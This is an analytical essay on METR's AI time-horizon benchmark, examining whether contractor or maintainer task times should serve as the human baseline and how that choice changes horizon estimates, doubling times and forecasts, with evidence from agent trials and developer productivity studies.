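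Maintainers may be faster for reasons other than what they have learned about the project, such as general skill. METR's baselines show that people differ a lot in speed even when everyone is new to a task. Kwa and colleagues found that baseliners' times are roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve. The arithmetic mean of a log-normal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its geometric mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. METR's arithmetic means are about 25% above its geometric means, so σ is about 0.67.

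With that spread, if two baseliners are picked at random and given the same task, the slower one takes at least 1.9 times as long in half of such pairs and more than 6.4 times as long in one pair out of 20. These figures are probably too low, because METR has only a few successful times for most tasks and leaves out the failures. A single ratio of 5.65, as on Issue 8, could therefore come from pairing a quick maintainer with a slow contractor. Four large ratios in the same direction are much harder to attribute to luck, though they could also arise if METR's staff are faster programmers in general.

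Research gives a mixed picture of how far general skill carries over to new code. Xia and colleagues found that developers with less than three years of professional experience spent 66% of their time on comprehension, those with three to five years 56%, and those with more than five years 44%. One senior developer said that most projects at the company were so similar that developers could predict the code from a requirements document, but that an unfamiliar kind of project would still take a long time to understand.

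At Microsoft, by contrast, the median time to a first contribution was about 20% longer for experienced hires than for those with little or no experience. The experienced hires may have received harder first assignments, so this does not show that experience slows people down. But skill learned elsewhere evidently did not substitute for knowledge of Microsoft's code and tools.

Selection can also make maintainers look faster. Developers who find a codebase confusing may leave, and those who remain may be people who would have been quick in it from the start. Turnover can be high, and one of Xia and colleagues' interviewees said that half the team sometimes left during maintenance. Selection also affects individual issues, because teams tend to give a bug to whoever can fix it fastest. The recorded time may therefore be that of the best-placed maintainer rather than a typical one.

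Authorship is harder to separate from familiarity, because writing code is a main way of getting to know it. An author also remembers which alternatives failed and why, which a later maintainer may never learn. The programmers in Naur's second case had been with their system since its design, so their ease in dealing with its faults could come from authorship, long practice or both. Krüger and colleagues found a higher correlation for repeated edits, which suggests that practice matters at least as much as authorship. But the two overlap, since people who frequently edit a file usually end up writing more of it.

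### An experiment to isolate familiarity

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, for the experiment in *Echoes of AI*. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without AI assistance. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned those solutions to new participants, who developed them further without AI. Their completion times did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. Everyone in the second phase worked on somebody else's solution, so authorship could not distort the comparison.

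A small change to this design would test the combined effect of familiarity and authorship. Some of the first participants would return, and the researchers would randomly assign each of them either their own solution or another person's version of the same feature. Participants who got their own code would have both written it and worked on it before, so separating the two effects would also require people who had already worked on code they didn't write.

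Researchers could do this with two repositories, A and B. They would assign programmers at random to work in one of them for four weeks. Everyone would then repair the same new bugs in both repositories, in code that no participant had written and from reports that no participant had contributed to. Suppose the typical times were as follows:

| | Repairs in A (minutes) | Repairs in B (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
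| Programmers who had worked in A | 10 | 80 |
| Programmers who had worked in B | 60 | 30 |

In repository A, the outsiders take 6 times as long as the insiders, while in repository B they take only 2.7 times as long. The geometric mean of the two ratios is

√(60/10 × 80/30) = 4,

so familiarity makes people four times as fast. The ratios differ because, in this invented example, the second group is 1.5 times as slow on any code. That exaggerates the gap in A and reduces it in B, and multiplying the ratios cancels it out. Any difference in difficulty between the repositories cancels too. Random assignment deals with selection, since nobody chooses the project that suits them.

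The researchers could put some bugs in code that participants had written, to measure the extra effect of authorship, and retest participants after three months away to measure forgetting. They could also include longer repairs, which METR's comparison lacks. But participants would have trained for only four weeks, so the result would probably understate a long-standing maintainer's advantage.

Cost is a likely reason such experiments are rare. Paying twenty programmers to work 40 hours a week for four weeks before timing them would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human baselines in METR's original study.

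## How the choice of human changes the AI's score

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the four published pairs of times are the main evidence for converting an AI's score from contractor time into maintainer time. The conversion depends on how the gap changes as tasks get longer. If contractors take 12 times as long as maintainers on every task, a 16-hour horizon in contractor time is an 80-minute horizon in maintainer time. If they instead lose about an hour at the start of each task and then work as fast as maintainers, it is nearly 15 hours.

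### A multiple or a fixed cost

Call the maintainer's time M and the contractor's time C. One simple model is a constant multiple,

C = k × M,

where k is the same for every task. This would be about right if outsiders were slower at every step, perhaps because they kept having to look things up. The other is a fixed cost,

C = M + F,

where F is the same number of minutes for every task. This would be about right if a newcomer spent F minutes installing tools and learning how the project is organised, and then worked at a maintainer's speed.

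METR's times fit a fixed difference between contractor and maintainer better than a fixed ratio. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, so the largest difference is less than one and a half times the smallest. The ratios run from 5.65 to 18.6, more than a threefold range. METR did not report this comparison, which is calculated from its published figures. Rounding the maintainers' times also affects the differences less than the ratios. If a maintainer needed 3 minutes rather than 5, the difference would grow by 2 minutes, while the ratio would rise by two thirds.

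But nearly all the evidence that contractors need a fixed amount of extra time, rather than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time, comes from Issue 8. The other three issues each took a maintainer 5 minutes, so they cannot show how the gap changes with task length. Contractors averaged 81 minutes on those three. Issue 8 took a maintainer 20 minutes, so a contractor would be expected to take 96 minutes if the extra time is fixed, or 324 if the multiple is constant. The contractor took 113 minutes, much closer to the first prediction, but stopped with a solution that scored only 0.25. If a complete solution had taken another three and a half hours, the total would have matched the constant multiple.

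A mixture of the two is also possible. The straight line that best fits the four pairs is roughly C = 70 + 2.1M. Under this fit, a newcomer loses 70 minutes at the start and then works at about half the maintainer's speed, which might happen if METR's staff were also faster programmers in general. We can't rule out a mixture with only four pairs, three of which have the same maintainer time.

F also cannot be 80 minutes in every case, because one of METR's baseliners finished a repair to a public project in 8 minutes. F presumably depends on how unusual the project's tools are, how clear the code is and how much the outsider has used the software before.

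### Converting a horizon

Changing the human changes the time attached to each task but not which tasks the AI solves. With a constant multiple, METR's formula, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), makes the effect easy to work out. If *t* is the contractor's time, the maintainer's time is t/k. Since log(t/k) = log t − log k, and likewise for *h*,

log h − log t = log(h/k) − log(t/k).

The same curve, with the same β, therefore fits the maintainer times if we replace *h* with *h*/*k*, so every AI's horizon is divided by *k*. If the horizon after *m* months is h₀ × 2^(m/D), dividing it by *k* gives (h₀/k) × 2^(m/D), which still doubles every *D* months. On a chart with a logarithmic horizon axis, the trend line moves down but keeps its slope.

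If a contractor takes a fixed F minutes longer than a maintainer, a task that takes the contractor *h* minutes takes the maintainer h − F. The table converts four contractor horizons using k = 12 (the geometric mean of the four ratios) and F = 80 minutes (the average of the four differences).

| Horizon in contractor time | Maintainer time if k = 12 (minutes) | Maintainer time if F = 80 (minutes) | Contractor ÷ maintainer if F = 80 |
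|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10 | 40 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 160 | 1.5 |
| 8 hours | 40 | 400 | 1.2 |
| 16 hours | 80 | 880 | 1.09 |

With the fixed cost, going from 2 to 4 contractor hours is a fourfold increase in maintainer time. Going from 4 to 8 is a 2.5-fold increase, and from 8 to 16 a 2.2-fold increase. Early growth looks faster in maintainer time, and the two scales then converge. At any moment, the doubling time in maintainer time is

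D × (1 − F/h),

where *h* is the contractor horizon. If contractor horizons double every seven months, maintainer horizons double at a rate of once every 2.3 months when *h* is 2 hours, and once every 6.4 months when it is 16 hours.

The latest AI models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and at that length the two formulas give very different results. Forty hours of contractor time is 3 hours 20 minutes of maintainer time if contractors take 12 times as long (k = 12), but 38 hours 40 minutes if they take a fixed 80 minutes longer (F = 80 minutes).

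A fixed overhead also makes reliable success harder to reach. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon and a typical β succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a contractor 24 minutes. In a repository where every job takes a contractor at least 80 minutes, there are no 24-minute tasks, and the agent's predicted success rate on even the most trivial repair is about 59%. Once the 50% horizon reaches 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 96 contractor minutes, or 16 maintainer minutes after subtracting the 80-minute overhead. Doubling the 50% horizon again, to 16 hours, raises the 80% horizon to 192 contractor minutes, or 112 maintainer minutes.

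These conversions illustrate work like METR's repository issues and don't make sense for its whole task suite. They would give an agent with a one-hour contractor horizon a maintainer horizon of minus 20 minutes. The suite includes questions that take people a few seconds, and METR designs its longer tasks to need little outside knowledge. Many of those longer tasks have no maintainer whose time could replace the contractor's.

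### The faster trend on SWE-bench Verified

METR saw something like the fixed-cost pattern when it repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 open-source repairs. Using the annotators' time labels, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the labels, which are meant to represent the time of someone already familiar with the codebase, may underestimate contractors' times by more on easy repairs than on hard ones.

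If so, an early model that can complete only the easiest repairs gets a horizon of a few minutes, although a contractor would need much longer for the same work. A later model completes harder repairs, whose labels are closer to contractor times. Its horizon is longer partly because the AI improved and partly because the labels understate contractor times by less on harder repairs.

METR's few timed attempts give a rough idea of whether this effect is large enough to explain the difference between the two doubling times METR found, 143 and 70 days. From the shortest category of labels to the 1-to-4-hour category, the assumed time rises from 3.9 minutes to 120, or 4.9 doublings. The baseliners' times on such tasks rose from about 33 minutes to roughly 147, or only 2.2 doublings. The same progress therefore counts as about 2.3 times as many doublings when measured by the labels. The two doubling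 times differ by a factor of 2.0, so this effect could account for the whole difference.

That close match depends on six tasks and on METR's assumption that the shortest category starts at 1 minute. If a prepared engineer would need the full 15 minutes for those repairs, the labels give 3 doublings rather than 4.9. That is 1.4 times as many as the baseliners' times give, so something else must explain the rest. Later models may have seen more of the benchmark in training, which is one reason OpenAI stopped using it. That exposure would also steepen the trend, regardless of whose times METR used.

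### Whether the gap closes on long tasks

Someone who works on an unfamiliar project for two weeks is hardly a newcomer by the end. This is a reason to discount the 5-to-18-fold gap when extrapolating to longer tasks. It also means contractor times may understate progress. Two tasks that take a newcomer 10 and 20 minutes may differ by more than a factor of two for an insider, because both of the newcomer's times include the same few minutes of orientation.

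However, learning on the job may not help much until tasks are fairly long. A newcomer who finishes in half an hour has had little chance to use what they learned in the first ten minutes. The ratio of contractors' times to maintainers' times could therefore stay roughly constant over short tasks and start to fall only on tasks of several hours or more.

The main objection is that longer tasks also require more context. Cotra argues that even projects with formally tracked goals benefit a lot when everyone involved understands the bigger picture, which written tickets do not fully capture. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without that picture to carry it out might itself take two months. The Microsoft study of new hires also suggests that context matters more in larger tasks, since newcomers took longest to match their colleagues on changes that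 spanned many files.

F may therefore grow with the length of the task. If a job would take a maintainer a 40-hour week and a contractor needs 80 minutes of orientation first, the ratio of the contractor's time to the maintainer's is 1.03. If the job depends on how the whole system fits together, and learning that takes the contractor two weeks, the contractor needs three weeks in all and the ratio is 3.

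The effect depends on how fast F grows compared with M. If F grows in proportion to M, then C = M + F is again a constant multiple of M. The relative gap between C and M shrinks if F grows more slowly than that and widens if it grows faster. Somewhat slower growth seems most likely, because much of what a person learns for one part of a job is useful for the rest, but nobody has measured it.

The ratio also depends on how people divide the work. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. If one newcomer does ten such tasks in turn, most of the learning happens once, and the total is not much more than 10M + F. If ten newcomers do one task each, each has to learn the project, and the total is 10M + 10F. The ratio for the whole project is then the same as for a single task, however long the project is.

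The contractor time for the first part of Issue 9 is missing. It would have helped to show whether contractors take a fixed amount of time longer than maintainers or a constant multiple of maintainers' time. A maintainer took 235 minutes, so a contractor would need 5 hours 15 minutes if the difference is a fixed 80 minutes, but 47 hours if contractors take 12 times as long. Contractors differ in speed, but rarely by enough to obscure a ninefold difference.

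### What the 2026 reanalyses tested

Several 2026 analyses examined how errors in the human times affect METR's results, but none compared insiders with outsiders. They covered random error, which makes some task times too high and others too low, and bias, which pushes the times in one direction. A maintainer's advantage is a bias, so averaging over more contractors would not remove it.

ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis tested both random and systematic error in the human times. Including the random error widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The systematic error it tested moved horizons by a factor of 2.3. That behaves like a constant multiple with k = 2.3, so the algebra implies that it should not change the doubling time. But the 2.3 comes from differences among baseliners who were all new to the tasks, and the typical gap between METR's contractors and maintainers was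 about a factor of 12.

The doubling times barely changed in any variation, which is good evidence that ordinary disagreement between baseliners does not create the trend. But the reanalysis doesn't cover a familiarity gap that changes with task length. ErnestScribbler identifies a similar bias but could not test for it with the public data. If stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest. Suppose METR's 2-hour tasks really do take an average baseliner 2 hours, but a task listed at 16 hours would take 32. An AI whose listed horizon grew from 2 to 16 hours would then have doubled its horizon four times rather than three. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check for this bias.

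In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimated that about 80% of individual baseline times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. These random errors do not simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have been overestimated or timed on someone who happened to work slowly. An AI that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done.

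METR estimated the effect using SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a data set with no noise. This correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For frontier models, METR suggested a reduction of around 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Random error alone can distort the recent part of the trend because the newest models are near the upper limit of the task suite.

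In the same note, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this assumed better performance than the model really had. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Short tasks can therefore affect the horizon, and subtracting a fixed time F changes their human times by the largest proportion. Refitting METR's curve to maintainer times could therefore give a horizon noticeably different from h − F.

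Nguyen and Fithian's October paper found that difficulty for AIs is nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. It fits a single flexible curve of difficulty against human time for all the AIs. This changed the results most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The analysis assumes that the human times are well measured and mean the same thing on every task, so it doesn't address random error, familiarity, or whose times should be used.

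Changing the human would still change the shape of that curve if contractors need a fixed amount of extra time, whereas a constant multiple would only slide it sideways. If a contractor needs 80 minutes more than a maintainer for any repair, repairs that take the maintainer 2 and 30 minutes take the contractor 82 and 110. If difficulty for an AI follows contractor time, those two repairs are almost equally hard for it, and the curve is nearly flat for short maintainer times. This can't explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, because the times in which they found it come mostly from contractors. Time spent reading instructions might explain it, since reading can take up much of a short task without making the task harder for an AI.

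Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability on a scale that doesn't use units of human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). This suggests that the AIs' relative positions depend mainly on which tasks they solve, and that the human times mostly convert those positions into minutes. Timing maintainers instead of contractors would probably change the conversion but not the AIs' ranking.

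### Why length matters for forecasts

A constant bias delays a forecast by a fixed amount. If maintainers are k times as fast as contractors at every task length, an AI reaches any given horizon in maintainer time D × log₂ k months after it reaches the same horizon in contractor time, where D is the doubling time in months. With k = 12, the delay is about 25 months for a doubling time of seven months and about 13 months for the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months. This error is serious, but it is the same for a one-day horizon as for a one-year horizon, and a good measurement of k at any task length would correct it at all lengths.

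Fast AI progress also limits how much the choice of human baseline changes the estimated date of human-level performance. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares AIs with people's actual reliability at each task length, rather than with a fixed 50%. In a follow-up discussion, its author reports that the horizon estimates are quite sensitive to the human baseline. But a stronger baseline moved the estimated date only from early to late 2026.

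A bias that varies with length changes the growth rate itself, so the error gets larger the further ahead one looks. Over any period,

maintainer doublings = contractor doublings + log₂(ratio at the start ÷ ratio at the end),

where the ratio is the contractor's time divided by the maintainer's. In the fixed-cost table, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.09 while the contractor horizon doubles three times, so the maintainer horizon doubles about 4.5 times. If the ratio instead rose from 3 to 6 because long tasks need more context, the maintainer horizon would double only twice.

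Suppose contractor horizons double every seven months, F is 80 minutes, and a forecaster has only maintainer times. The forecaster sees the horizon rise from 40 to 160 minutes in seven months and concludes that it doubles every 3.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) after another 21 months, but it would actually take about 38 months. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the prediction would be 29 months too early, a larger error than the 25 months from ignoring a constant 12-fold gap.

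In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR argued that even errors correlated with task length would not affect the long-run doubling time much, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the ratio of contractor time to maintainer time fell from 12 to 1 over that whole span, maintainer horizons would double about 17 times in the same period, and the long-run doubling time would shorten only moderately, from 7 months to 5.5. But if the same fall took place between 2 and 16 contractor hours, the doubling time over that stretch would drop from 7 months to 3.2.

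Estimates of recent acceleration are therefore much more sensitive to the choice of human than the trend since 2019 is. METR's note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the related point that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so if METR consistently overestimates or underestimates how long they take humans, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. According to METR, the January 2026 task suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original.

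METR's use of only successful attempts could cause an error of this sort. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them 1 to 100. If both have successful baselines, their recorded times would be about the same, presumably because people who would need 50 hours seldom finish. The contributor also distrusts METR's estimates for one of their own tasks, which are 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one. People who lack context are probably more likely to give up, so leaving out failures may remove the attempts that unfamiliarity slowed the most, and long tasks give people more opportunity to fail.

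Steady progress can even look like acceleration. If an AI's maintainer horizon doubles regularly from 40 to 80, 160, 320 and 640 minutes, and contractors take 80 minutes longer than maintainers on every task, the contractor horizons are 120, 160, 240, 400 and 720 minutes. Those grow by 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. A large fixed difference is implausible on METR's self-contained tasks, many of which take less than 80 minutes in total, so this effect probably explains little of the acceleration METR has reported. It would matter more for a benchmark of repairs to large existing codebases.

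The AI results alone are unlikely to reveal such a distortion. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit equally well but give very different forecasts. If the gap between insiders' and newcomers' times slowly narrows or widens with task length, it would bend the trend in much the same way as a real change in the pace of AI progress. Telling the two apart would require timing both groups on the same long tasks.

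## Whether an AI agent is more like a contractor or a maintainer

The results of AI agents can help to choose between the two human scales. Agents resemble insiders in one respect if they succeed about as often as maintainer times predict, and newcomers if contractor times predict their results better. Kwa and colleagues made this comparison in early 2025 on the six tasks from METR's own repository, and contractor times fitted better.

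### Three 2024 models on METR's issues

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, mostly with five attempts per task. A solution scored 1 if a maintainer could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The average marks were:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
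| Issue 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The most surprising failure is Issue 11, which involved commenting ten files and took a maintainer 5 minutes. In about 30 attempts, no agent completed it. GPT-4o averaged 0.02, which would result from one score of 0.25 and 11 scores of zero.

For a more exact comparison, the table below uses METR's formula for predicting success to estimate how well each of the three models should have done on the four tasks that both a maintainer and a contractor attempted. The inputs are a typical β of 0.86 and the models' 50% horizons on METR's main tasks, which were about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. The table treats average marks as success rates, which is only roughly right.

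| Model | Actual average | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from contractor times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| o1 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Contractor times predict the success rates of all three models much better, but only on average. Issue 1, Issue 11 and the second part of Issue 9 took contractors 81, 93 and 69 minutes, so the formula gives o1 a 32–38% chance of solving each. o1 nearly always solved Issue 1 and the second part of Issue 9, but never solved Issue 11. With so few tasks, the averages may fit well partly by luck.

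The agents also failed for different reasons than the contractors, who often did not know the project's tools, such as DVC. The agents consistently knew the tools and techniques but seemed to struggle with the larger context of a real codebase. This might explain the pattern in the marks, since adding a missing folder mostly requires general knowledge, while commenting ten files requires understanding what each one is for.

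The models sometimes lacked context because they didn't look for it. In another METR task, the agents could read a local document about an unfamiliar programming interface, but they typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the document only after an error. A contractor who needs an hour to learn DVC and an agent that doesn't read the documentation may do equally badly on a task, but they would need different help.

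These results are now dated. Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, should succeed about 85% of the time on a task that takes a contractor 93 minutes. If it still failed Issue 11, that would be strong evidence that project knowledge is an obstacle separate from task length. A brief search found no rerun of the six tasks with 2026 models. A rerun would also be harder to interpret, because METR has published code under the repository's name and newer models may have seen it in training.

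### Albanie's onboarding argument

If agents fail because they lack knowledge of the project, giving them that knowledge should help them a great deal. Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2025 that it would, and that time horizons would therefore soon rise well above METR's trend.

Albanie rounds the gap between contractors' and maintainers' task times to tenfold and attributes it mainly to what maintainers have already learned. Agents lack most of the material that staff learn from, such as chat threads, emails, plans and records of past work. But they read much faster than people, so once they have this material they should gain most of what people gain from onboarding, and perhaps more. Many long and valuable tasks depend on such knowledge, while METR's trend comes from tasks that need little of it. The trend would therefore underestimate what agents will achieve on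 long, realistic work.

Project knowledge could greatly increase an agent's measured horizon with no improvement in the model. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon in contractor time, and project knowledge then makes it as capable as a maintainer, so it can do tasks that take a maintainer two hours. If contractors take 12 times as long on those tasks, the agent's horizon in contractor time rises to 24 hours. If contractors take only a fixed 80 minutes longer, it rises to 3 hours 20 minutes.

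Onboarding clearly helps people work faster, although Albanie acknowledges that some of the tenfold gap may reflect skill. It is less clear that onboarding helps agents succeed. A contractor probably spends much of the extra hour reading and installing tools, which an agent can do in minutes. A time horizon depends on whether the agent succeeds, not on how long it takes, so knowledge that saves a contractor an hour lengthens an agent's horizon only if the agent would have failed without it.

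In METR's 2025 experiment, agents had the repository and some basic tools, but not the team's conversations. Since then, many projects have added a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which an agent loads when it starts work. *Agent READMEs* (2025) likens these files to a long-term memory, because they spare developers from explaining the same conventions and test commands in every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). Agents can also keep their own records. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, lists one that maintains a private index of project notes and another that saves transcripts of its sessions.

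The context files that Gloaguen and colleagues studied average only 641 words, while Albanie imagines an agent that knows the 100 most relevant repositories, a thousand issues and ten thousand emails in detail.

So far, context files have made little difference to whether agents succeed. Gloaguen and colleagues gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects. Context files written by the projects' developers raised success by 2.4% on average, and files written by AI lowered it by 2%. Neither result differed significantly from the result with no file, and the files raised costs by over 20% on average.

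Newer models gave a similar result. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude passed the tests in 53% of attempts without any project guide and 56% with the full context file, while GPT-5.5 passed 59% without and 57% with. Khatri also gave the agents a wiki to consult, which was about 10 times as long as the context file for one project and about 18 times as long for another. With the wiki, Claude again passed 56% and GPT-5.5 passed 53%. Khatri examined the near misses and attributed them to a lack of skill rather than missing knowledge. In one, the agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug.

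In another near miss, which is less clear, the accepted change renewed login tokens in advance, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a maintainer might have known which behaviour the project's developers wanted. A general guide to the project may not cover that preference.

Khatri's sample was also small. With 17 tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference in success. In both studies, context could add little to the task descriptions the agents received. Gloaguen and colleagues used an AI agent to rewrite each task as a detailed specification, averaging 212 words, while METR's Issue 8 had a one-sentence description. Khatri used the descriptions from the original pull requests, which developers write for changes they have already worked out.

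Context did save time in one of Khatri's projects, where the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes and the guide included a warning about this. With the guide always in its context, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and took nearly a quarter less time. Maintainers save time in the same way when they know which tests they can skip. The comparison covers only five tasks. Such a saving also would not change a time horizon.

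An agent can also read something quickly without using it well. Khatri cites 2024 research in which models often overlooked material in the middle of a long prompt. Newer models may do better, but an agent that loads ten thousand emails has not necessarily learned what a maintainer would learn from them.

The evidence suggests that written guides alone will not produce the predicted jump. It doesn't refute Albanie, though, because even the longest wikis were guides to a project rather than its team's emails, conversations and plans. METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2025, but mostly on tasks that need little project knowledge, so better onboarding can explain little of the speedup.

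### Code that agents may already know

An agent may also know things about a project that a newly hired contractor would not. AI models train on large amounts of public code, so a model may have read a project's code and years of its discussions before its first task there. It may even have seen the accepted fix for a task, which is one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. An agent could therefore be new to a company's private code but much closer to an insider on a public project such as Django.

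METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reports a result on public code that looks quite different from the one on METR's own issues. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours per issue. Its solutions passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval: 19% to 57%).

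Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's main tasks. At the maintainers' time of 1.3 hours per issue, the formula predicts about 44% success, close to the actual result. If contractors would have needed 12 times as long, it predicts 9%, which is outside the confidence interval. If they would have needed a fixed 80 minutes more, it predicts 30%, which is inside the interval. So the agent's result is consistent with maintainer times, and also with contractor times if contractors need only an hour or so more on these projects.

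Exposure in training may have helped, but the experiment can't show whether it did. Some agents found the original developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts. Remembering a solution from training would be much harder to detect. Less troubling explanations are also possible. METR had already set up the software, so the agent could start work immediately. Both projects also have public discussions and well-documented code, so much of what a maintainer knows was available to the agent.

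However, a solution that passes the tests can still need work. METR examined 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none was ready to merge. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation, and many broke the project's formatting rules. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a solution, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

METR's researchers made those judgments, rather than the projects' maintainers. For its March 2026 review of SWE-bench repairs, METR asked four maintainers to assess 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that had been accepted.

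Some of the rejected changes were badly written or did not follow the project's standards, as one might expect from a newcomer. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be out of date. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults.

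Contractors did somewhat better on METR's internal issues, where three of their four solutions scored high enough to be merged. Four solutions are too few for a firm comparison, and the tasks were different.

The reviews also suggest that researchers could test context files better by asking maintainers to review changes made with and without them. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow the instructions in these files well, but measured success with automated tests, which do not check most of a project's conventions. The files might help agents satisfy maintainers more than they help them pass tests.

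### Agents working alongside maintainers

If an agent has a newcomer's knowledge of a project, it should help another newcomer more than it helps a maintainer. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The study's 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each contributed about 1,500 changes. They listed real issues they wanted to work on, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

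Across 246 issues averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, two of which concern familiarity. AI slowed developers more on the issues they knew better, and developers said it did not use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. A maintainer who already knows what to change gains little from a suggestion and still has to check it. The researchers thought people working in unfamiliar code might well see a substantial speedup.

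This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers randomised the use of AI, not familiarity, so the familiar issues may also have differed from the rest in some other way. They also warn that they had too little data to compare groups of issues reliably.

The slowdown also does not describe current AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

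The returning developers presumably knew their projects at least as well as before. If AI did go from slowing them down to speeding them up, the likely reason is better AI or more practice with it. The new recruits came from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, where one might expect AI to help more. Their estimated gain was smaller, but the two groups' intervals overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity.

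METR regards the new estimates as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed developers up materially.

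Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the effect is this large, and the developers in the first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

One of the new designs METR considered gives every participant the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

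A fixed task prevents developers from holding back the work that suits AI best. But it loses the main strength of the 2025 trial, which was that people worked on code they had known for years. To find out how much AI helps maintainers, METR would need a fixed task in a project that all the participants already know.

### Which person to compare with

METR has practical reasons for using people with little context. It makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents, and it considers timing people consistently more important than choosing any particular convention. The results on its internal issues also suggested that an AI's time horizon corresponds better to a newcomer's work than to an insider's.

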